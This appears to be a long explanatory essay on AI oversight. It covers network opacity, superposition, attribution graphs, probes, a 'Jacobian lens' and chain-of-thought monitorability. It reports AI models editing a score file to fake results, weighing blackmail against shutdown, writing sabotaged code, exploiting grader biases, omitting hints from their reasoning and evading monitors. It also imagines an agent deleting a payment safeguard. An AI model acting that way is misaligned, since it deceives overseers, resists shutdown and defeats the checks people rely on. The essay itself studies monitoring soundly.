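| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. The unit $h_1$ equals the number of inputs that are on, and $h_2$ is 1 only when both are on. Subtracting $h_2$ twice from $h_1$ therefore gives 0 when both inputs are on.

Computer scientists call this problem "exclusive or". *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025) explains that it appears in a standard textbook because no straight line can separate the cases that should give 1 from those that should give 0. A model that only adds up weighted inputs therefore fails. An exercise for the same textbook, *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, shows that the best such model answers 0.5 for every input.

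Each case takes seven operations, so at one operation a second the developer could check all four in about half a minute. If someone had typed $-1$ in place of $-2$, the network would answer 1 when both inputs were on, and she would soon find the wrong number. She can do both because the network is small and she knows what it is supposed to compute.

### The same arithmetic at full size

Mistral Large 4 is a language model from the French company Mistral. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for it, of which 52 billion are active at a time, because the model sends each token through only some of its parts. As a rule of thumb, each active parameter takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition to a running total. One token therefore takes about

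$$2 \times 52\ \text{billion} = 1.04 \times 10^{11}\ \text{operations}$$

A person who did one operation a second and never slept would need about 3,300 years to do the calculations for one token. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 3.3 million years. This estimate leaves out some of the work, such as comparing each token with earlier text, so the true figures are higher.

More people would not help much. If a change to the payment code goes live after 20 minutes, tracing a single token in that time would take 87 million people, even if they could all work at once. (They could not, because many of the operations need the results of earlier ones.)

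The numbers inside a trained network have no labels, and for the most part nobody chose what they should stand for. This makes a decision hard to follow even though a computer can record every operation. An accountant can check a large spreadsheet without redoing every multiplication because she can look at subtotals with labels such as "wages" and "rent".

### Training leaves no written rules

Developers who write an algorithm's rules by hand know what the rules are, although even simple rules can interact in complicated ways that surprise them. Nobody specifies the method that a trained network uses. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that neither the network's developer nor its operator knows in advance how it will treat an unfamiliar case.

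A second small network shows why:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

This network gives the same four answers as the one above but reaches them differently, since each inner unit responds when one particular input is on and the other is off. If the four cases were the training examples, training could produce either network, and no test on those cases would tell them apart. But if a faulty sensor set both inputs to 0.5, the counting network would answer 1 and the comparing network would answer 0. The developer could predict this by reading the networks, since neither has more than seven operations, but with 52 billion active parameters she would have to run the network to find out.

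### Superposition

A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a date. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that some units match a single feature, but one unit often represents many unrelated concepts. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a unit that may respond to city names, date formats, pieces of program code and people's names, depending on the context. The developer therefore cannot reliably read the network's intermediate results by looking at one unit at a time.

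The leading explanation is superposition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units and letting the combinations overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this by training small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when the features occurred often, but stored additional ones in overlapping form when they were rare.

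Two units could hold five features like this, with the combinations spaced evenly around a circle:

| Feature in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| City name | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Date | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Program code | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Surname | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Price | 0.31 | −0.95 |

If unit 1 has a value of 0.31, the text may contain a date or a price, and the developer has to check unit 2 to tell which, so she cannot interpret either unit alone. In a large model, she would have to find the right combinations among thousands of units, without a table showing what each combination means.

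The overlap also causes errors. If a text contains both a city name and program code, the two rows add up to 0.19 and 0.59, which is the pattern for a date at 62 percent strength, although the text contains no date. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. If the five features occur independently, two or more appear together in about one text in 1,000 when each is present in 1 percent of texts, and in 81 percent of texts when each is present in half of them.

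*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner representations. This is a problem for a monitor because a feature can be both rare and safety-critical. Training rewards whatever helps on the training examples, and code that quietly removes a safeguard against double charging is probably uncommon among those examples.

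Much of this research uses simplified models, so how large networks arrange their features is less certain. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also questions the assumption that each feature corresponds to one fixed combination, or direction, and predicts that relying on it will give only a partial understanding of these networks. If so, even the completed table would leave some of the computation unexplained.

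### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

People call an algorithm a black box for different reasons. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three: corporate or government secrecy, a lack of technical expertise among the people affected, and complexity that comes from the way machine learning works.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. The model was opaque because it was secret, and the company could have ended that kind of opacity by publishing it. An organisation whose staff cannot read code can train them or hire someone who can.

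Neither remedy works for complexity. Anyone can download the parameters of Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, and plenty of engineers understand every type of operation it performs, but tracing one token would still take any of them the same 3,300 years. Complexity is therefore the only one of Burrell's three sources of opacity that remains for experts with full access.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed for the prediction. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human limits leave room for disagreement over only a few orders of magnitude. One person might allow a minute and another a 40-hour week, which is 2,400 times as long. A person would need about 720,000 such weeks to step through the calculations for a single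 token from Mistral Large 4.

Whether a person can follow a model's decision step by step depends more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

He also notes that following one decision can be much easier than understanding the whole model. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have more than a million endpoints. A monitor can follow any one case in 20 steps, which may be enough for a real-time check, but she would have to survey the whole tree to know what its output will be for next month's cases.

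A weaker requirement, which Lipton calls decomposability, is that each part of a model should have an intuitive meaning. For example, a step in a medical decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Because of superposition, individual units lack such meanings. Even when a number seems easy to interpret, people can misinterpret it. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immune systems. This could happen if the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

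### Checking without a specification

Bainbridge's computer made decisions too fast for its operator to follow, but it used specified rules, so the operator could in principle check a record of its decisions afterwards. A trained network often has no specified rules for its decisions. If the developer could check every multiplication behind the deleted safeguard, she would almost certainly find them all correct. To call the result a mistake, she has to compare it with something outside the network, such as the shop's refund policy or her own judgement.

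Some networks have a clear task even though nobody wrote the method they use. The small network should answer 1 when exactly one input is on, and a chess program has to make legal moves. A monitor can check such outputs much as the dispatcher checked the van's round. But people often train a network because they cannot write down what makes an answer right, and then the monitor has no quick test to apply.

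This increases the time each review takes, $c$. Suppose the online shop refuses a refund. If the refusal came from a written rule that ends refunds after 30 days, the reviewer checks the purchase date in 30 seconds. If it came from a network, she may have to read the order, the complaint and the customer's history and decide for herself, which might take five minutes. With 120 refusals an hour and one full-time reviewer, coverage falls from 100 percent to 10 percent.

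Opacity can also lower the catch rate, $d$, because a faulty decision may look fine until someone sees the reason for it. Lipton describes a model, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted whether pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, which matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, patients with asthma would get less of the care that had kept them alive.

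A doctor who read "asthma lowers the risk" would object immediately, but if they saw only a low score for one patient, they could attribute it to the patient's age or test results and might well accept it.

In signal detection theory, the second doctor has less evidence for telling faulty decisions from sound ones. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 when she sees both the decision and its rule, but only 1 when she sees the decision alone. If she wrongly queries 16 percent of sound decisions in both cases, she catches 84 percent of faulty decisions when she sees the rule and 50 percent when she doesn't. These sensitivities are invented, and a reason helps only a reviewer who reads it, but it is plausible that reviewers catch fewer faulty decisions when they can't see the rule.

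A neural network's failures are also harder to anticipate. Lipton cites image-recognition networks that misclassify pictures after changes too slight for a person to see. He argues that people lose nothing by handing control to a model that makes mistakes only where they would, but that human supervision may always have some value if the model fails on cases people find easy.

A reviewer who can check only a tenth of a system's actions has to guess which ones are likely to be faulty, and the familiar signs that a case is difficult may not help her. Testing a network on a large sample can show how often it fails on similar cases, but is much less useful for predicting which case it will fail on next.

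### Are people any easier to follow?

In a 2018 paper, Zerilli and colleagues question how much this opacity should count against machines. They accept that neural networks create a tension between capability and transparency, and favour a legal right to an explanation. But they think critics demand more transparency from algorithms than human decision-makers can provide.

Much of the evidence comes from the courts. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to justify it. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. Even when a judge explains how much weight each factor received, the mental process that assigned those weights remains hidden. Zerilli and colleagues also quote a researcher who says that a loan applicant's chances with a human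 credit checker depend heavily on the first few seconds and on grooming.

People may be especially concerned about algorithms because they overrate their understanding of one another. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, attributes this explanation to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues.

Zerilli and colleagues propose that a machine's explanations should resemble the reasons people give. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by reasons rather than by physics or design. Saying that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her behaviour without describing her neurons. Similarly, a driver could learn that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night.

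In 2018 a House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such a rule could keep the technology out of the fields that have most to gain from it. They think the explanation required should depend on the stakes of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, though they accept a stricter standard for machines that become much more accurate and less biased than people.

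Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with two arguments for treating machines differently from people. One uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. An explanation in terms of reasons would be that the stability software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This leaves out the most useful fact, that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed.

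Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations matter for people too. If someone shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, the disorder explains the behaviour better than any supposed intention. But scientists often cannot explain human behaviour from the structure of the brain, and nobody can easily rewire a brain. Engineers can inspect and change a program, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold them more responsible for what it does.

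Their other argument concerns networks that do not seem to have reasons at all. They imagine one that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 input values and relies on an internal feature such as

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

No ordinary belief corresponds to what the network computes. The network may be such that it would have answered "dog" if one pixel had been blue, but knowing this may not help anyone predict its answer to the next picture. Dennett allowed explanations by reasons only where they reliably predict behaviour, so by his standard they do not apply here. Someone might offer a simplified account in everyday terms, but people could not confirm that it matched the network's computation.

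The point about prediction is strong, and it matters because a monitor needs to know what the system will do next. The Lion Air argument supports less than it appears to, because engineers could read the 737 MAX software, since people had written it. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that for truly opaque networks people must rely on explanations of the design, but a large language model's internal design consists of billions of unlabelled numbers. Inspecting the design can still help people check what surrounds the network, including how many sensors feed it.

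In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. Hill argues against the second premise, which seems vulnerable because a parole board and the algorithm that replaces it could both be too opaque.

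The capacity problem is much the same whether the human or the neural network is more opaque. A judge decides a few cases a day, and an appeal court can spend months on one of them. A system that is no more opaque than the judge but decides thousands of cases an hour leaves no time for that kind of review. Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that a single algorithm's decisions can affect millions of people, and answer that a supreme court's do too. This is a fair answer about reach, but it does not address speed. People also have long experience of how colleagues go wrong, for instance when tired or in a hurry, and much less experience of how neural networks do.

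### Using models that people can follow

Courts and hospitals could avoid some of these difficulties by choosing simpler models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that they should use models that are interpretable from the start, because adding explanations to a black box is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm.

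One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts another arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as the risk-assessment tool COMPAS, and both got roughly a third of cases wrong. A judge can apply the list in seconds, see that it counts youth against a defendant, and decide whether to accept that.

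How much accuracy people lose by using interpretable models depends on the task. Zerilli and colleagues report that more inspectable methods, such as regression and decision trees, tend to do worse than deep networks. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, many of the comparisons needed to settle the question don't exist. Caruana and colleagues did make one for pneumonia in 2015, and found that a model whose separate effects doctors could read on graphs predicted deaths about as well as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

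A simple method can also match a network's accuracy but become hard to follow in the process. Lipton cites a case in which linear models came close to neural networks only after the inputs had been processed so heavily that their meaning was no longer clear. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can work through them, but a shallow tree can draw fewer distinctions. Choosing a model that people can follow is therefore likely to reduce accuracy only a little when a few meaningful facts carry most of the information, as in a criminal record, and a lot when the input is raw text or pixels.

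A small loss may be worth accepting if it makes review possible. If a share $e$ of decisions is faulty and people correct every fault they recognise in time, the share that remains is $e(1 - kd)$. Using the coverage and catch rates from the earlier illustrations, and assuming that the readable model makes slightly more errors, gives:

| | Errors made | Coverage | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
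| Opaque model, with review | 4% | 10% | 50% | 3.8% |
| Readable model, with review | 5% | 100% | 84% | 0.8% |
| Opaque model, no review | 4% | 0% | – | 4% |
| Readable model, no review | 5% | 0% | – | 5% |

The readable model does much better than the opaque one if someone reviews its decisions, and worse if nobody does. The table leaves out the time spent on sound decisions that the reviewer questions by mistake. A court that hears a few cases a day can review decisions and so benefit from the readable model, but a trading firm whose computers complete thousands of trades a second cannot. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy institutions that dislike new methods, and the last two rows show when that would be a real loss.

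Nobody has built a model that writes working software and that a person can step through in reasonable time, so the developer cannot choose one for her coding agents.

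## How far explanations and interpretability tools help the monitor

If the developer cannot step through a network's calculations, she may still be able to get a shorter account of what it did. This could be a diagram of the main internal steps, a score that rises when a particular internal pattern is present, or the reasoning the model wrote down before acting. Its usefulness depends on how much human time it takes, how much of the model's behaviour it covers and whether it accurately describes what the model did. An inaccurate account can be worse than none, because it may lead her to approve a change she would otherwise have questioned.

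### How an attribution graph works

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. One of its most detailed products is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In that paper's introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised the sentence.

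To find out, the researchers went through seven steps:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the model. Because of superposition, the model's own units rarely have one meaning each, so the substitute imitates them with a much larger set of "features", few of which are active at once. Haiku's substitute had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.
2. They labelled the features by reading passages in which each one was strongly active and naming what the passages had in common, such as Texas.
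3. They added "error nodes" for whatever the substitute got wrong on this prompt. They also copied the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, without explaining it.
4. They calculated how strongly each active feature pushed each later one up or down, and drew these effects as arrows.
5. They removed the features and arrows that had little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features about tenfold and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.
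6. They grouped features with similar meanings and roles by hand.
7. They changed some of these groups in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

The strength of an arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \times w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 2.0 from "Texas", 1.5 from "say a capital", 0.3 directly from "Dallas" and 0.7 from error nodes. Its total input is 4.5, of which the labelled features explain 84 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

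In the actual graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which combined with the features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model also used a weaker, direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model's answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that appears nowhere in the text.

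### What a graph costs and what it leaves out

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt, successful or not, takes two hours, one good explanation takes a full working day. It explains one token, and the developer's ten agents take 9,600 actions during that day.

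Even a successful graph shows only a small fraction of what the model did. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model without corrections, it chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because they had left out prompts on which the model was very confident. Error nodes correct the substitute's output for a particular prompt, but they do not explain anything.

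Because the graphs do not explain attention, they can leave out the most interesting part of how a model reached its answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. A graph of the agent's decision to delete the safeguard might similarly lead back to the deleted line of code without showing why the agent picked that line.

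The graph may also describe a mechanism that only the substitute model uses. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside the substitute and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more as they passed through further layers. Direct tests on the original model help, but they are coarse because researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the layer where the effect is largest.

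Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that the method would miss an important safety-relevant computation. A graph that shows nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Hours of analysis are easier to justify when the finding applies to many actions. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the programs that grade a model's answers during training. When asked for the best ingredient for soup, it said chocolate. Features representing those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant to the subject. A few days of analysis could be worthwhile if it uncovers a trait like this before a company releases a model to millions of people, but the method is much too slow to check a single action in real time.

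### Automating the analysis

Since then, researchers have handed much of the labelling and grouping to other language models. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It groups units that respond to the same parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the answer. One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone. Descriptions are judged by how closely these predictions match the real behaviour.

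On questions like the one about Dallas, machine-written descriptions of what the groups respond to scored an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for human labels. Machine-written descriptions of the groups' effects on the answer scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for human labels. So the machine descriptions were about as good as the human ones or better, at least when another machine read them.

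Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method that costs about 5 to 60 cents a graph. They estimate that the equivalent manual work takes one to two researcher-hours. Their program found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions that required one. In two of the other three, it missed the relevant features, and in the third, the graph did not contain any.

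They also tried an open-ended search, in which their program labelled graphs for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and a language model ranked the graphs by how interesting they were. People looked at the top ten and found two worth reporting. Labelling all 1,000 by hand would have taken six months to a year of full-time work, while the program did it for about $50, or 5 cents a graph. But nobody looked at the other 990, so the search shows how to find something interesting cheaply but not how much it missed, and an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour would need to know both.

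*Circuit Oracle* lets ready-made AI agents query the graph themselves. On three safety-related tasks, including uncovering knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, the paper reports that this approach matched or outperformed specialised methods that don't use the graph. That is encouraging for automation, but the graph added little where the approach only matched the other methods.

Patel and colleagues tested only one model, which has 2 billion parameters, and their labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew was there. The open-source library described in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters in its published tests, but Mistral Large 4 has 75 times as many. Automated labelling also doesn't fix error nodes or unexplained attention, because those gaps arise before labelling starts. Automation has greatly reduced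 the time people spend on each graph, but it has done much less to improve the graph's coverage or its faithfulness to the model.

### Probes

A probe gives up the full explanation and answers one question about the model's internal state. The usual kind is a weighted sum of the values $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of units inside the network:

$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

Researchers collect examples whose correct labels they know, such as honest and deceptive replies, and a training procedure finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate them. The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Running the probe adds almost no computation to running the model, and a person only has to review the alarms.

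The overlapping features in the last section's example can cause a probe to make errors. A probe for dates could use the date's two values, 0.31 and 0.95, as its weights, with $b$ equal to zero and a threshold of 0.5. A text with only a date then scores 1.0 and a text with only a city name scores 0.31, so the probe classifies both correctly. But a text with a city name and program code scores 0.62, so the probe wrongly reports a date.

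Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They set the threshold so that a probe raised an alarm on 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, and it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their test scenarios. If a model wrote 10,000 responses, ten of them deceptive, such a probe would catch nearly all ten and raise about 100 false alarms. At two minutes per review, a person could check every alarm in under four hours, while checking every response would take more than eight 40-hour weeks.

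Such a warning sign would help the developer choose which tenth of her agents' actions to review. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence. Their figures come from scenarios they built, and a probe may respond to something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples. It also cannot detect faults that nobody thought to collect examples of. A probe trained to detect code that weakens a safety check might still miss the change to the safeguard against double charging if the agent's internal state represented that change as a routine cleanup.

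### Reading words from the internal state

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the "Jacobian lens", a tool people can use without choosing a question in advance. It translates a model's internal state into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Let $h_\ell$ be the list of numbers it holds at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ the list from which it chooses its next token. The lens uses the average effect of small changes in the first list on the second:

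$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. Researchers average because a state may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt, and they use the lens to find states that generally lead to it. To read a particular state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and pass the result through the model's last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form the list.

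Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". As with Texas and California, the intermediate step helped determine the answer.

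A monitor could read such a list in a second or two, and some lists would give her reason to investigate. Anthropic trained one model to write subtly sabotaged code. When it began responding to ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", even where the code looked unremarkable. The lens showed no such words for an unmodified model. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the system's score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model entered the false values.

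However, a monitor can't tell from a word on the list what the model will do. Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged situation in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. "Blackmail" appeared on the list while the model was reading the emails, but the model never made a threat. A monitor who stopped the model whenever that word appeared would have raised a false alarm. The list also contained "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed the patterns behind those words, the model did sometimes threaten blackmail. This was useful to the testers because it showed that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged.

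The lens also picks out only patterns that form a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic also found that well-practised skills can bypass these patterns entirely. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked. If deleting an inconvenient line is a similarly practised skill for a coding agent, the lens might show nothing unusual when the agent deletes a safeguard.

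An answer of 1,000 tokens, read at ten layers, also produces 10,000 lists, which would take a person nearly three hours to get through at one second each. A person or a machine therefore has to choose which lists are worth reading. Outsiders can check the method, since Anthropic has published the code and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. But a handful of striking examples isn't enough to work out the catch rate or the false-alarm rate, which a monitor would need to know before relying on the method.

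### Chain of thought

The easiest explanation to get is the one the model writes itself. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read it without special tools or knowledge of neural networks. If an agent writes that it will remove the duplicate-payment check to get a test to pass, the developer can learn this in seconds by reading it, while a day spent on an attribution graph might not reveal it.

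If the ten agents took a combined 1,200 actions an hour and each action came with 200 tokens of reasoning, six to ten people would have to read without a break to keep up, so companies use machine checkers to read most of it.

The harder problem is that a model's stated reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works out the last digit. But the model's explanation of how it got 95 gives the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, but it isn't the one the network used. When the same model had to find the cosine of a large number, its response sometimes described having done a calculation, but Anthropic could find no trace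 of that calculation in the network.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of omission occurs. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

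Claude's reasoning was longer when it left out the hint, averaging about 2,060 tokens instead of 1,440. A person would need three to five minutes to read the longer version and would still not learn about the hint, the most important fact. Extra training that rewarded correct answers on hard problems made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

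The chain of thought can still be useful despite these results. A model can adopt a hinted answer without any reasoning, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that merely justifies an answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. When the task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models had much more trouble keeping their intentions out of it. METR reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after repeating the hint experiment with hints that took some work to use.

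A chain of thought is likely to be more informative about a long, complicated plan than about a single careless edit, such as deleting one line of payment code, because an agent hardly needs to reason to make that edit. A developer is therefore less likely to catch such a mistake by reading the chain of thought.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

How much a monitor can learn from a model's chain of thought, which researchers call its monitorability, may also change from one model to the next. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but fragile, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* recalls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that monitorability decreased from the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has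 tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most lengths of output.

OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the results with hints.

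Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Both findings can be true, but they are not independent if the flags relied partly on the chain of thought. Suppose two models misbehave equally often, but a monitor recognises 80 percent of the first model's misbehaviour and 40 percent of the second's. The second model would receive half as many flags. Weaker detection is unlikely to fully explain the fall in flags, because OpenAI has other evidence for better behaviour and flags can also come from the actions themselves, but it makes the fall harder to interpret.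 OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

Future models could write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra uses a "looped Transformer", a network that runs information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes a token. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent. They expect other companies to take the technique further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

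### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can be accurate and still not help the person who reads it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by asking 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions.

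People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good, and people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. The model made these mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and far more bathrooms than normal. The researchers think the formula overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment itself.

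The two-fact formula easily meets Lipton's standard of a model that a person can step through in reasonable time. But following a model is evidently different from noticing that it is wrong, because a participant could check every multiplication and still accept an absurd price.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) got a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check. This benefit shrank or disappeared when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a correct answer.

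Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a matter of costs and benefits. Let $L$ be the loss from one missed fault and $v$ the value of a minute of the reviewer's time. With the fault rate $e$, catch rate $d$ and review time $c$ (in minutes) from earlier, and ignoring false alarms, a review is worthwhile if

$$e \times d \times L > c \times v$$

If one change in 100 is faulty, a developer recognises 80 percent of the faults when she reviews changes, and a missed fault costs $1,000, then each review saves $8 on average. If her time is worth $1 a minute, she should spend up to eight minutes on a review. An explanation that cuts the review from ten minutes to two therefore makes it worth doing. But if the explanation takes a minute to read and she still has to do the ten-minute review, the total rises to eleven minutes, and she has even more reason to approve the change unread.

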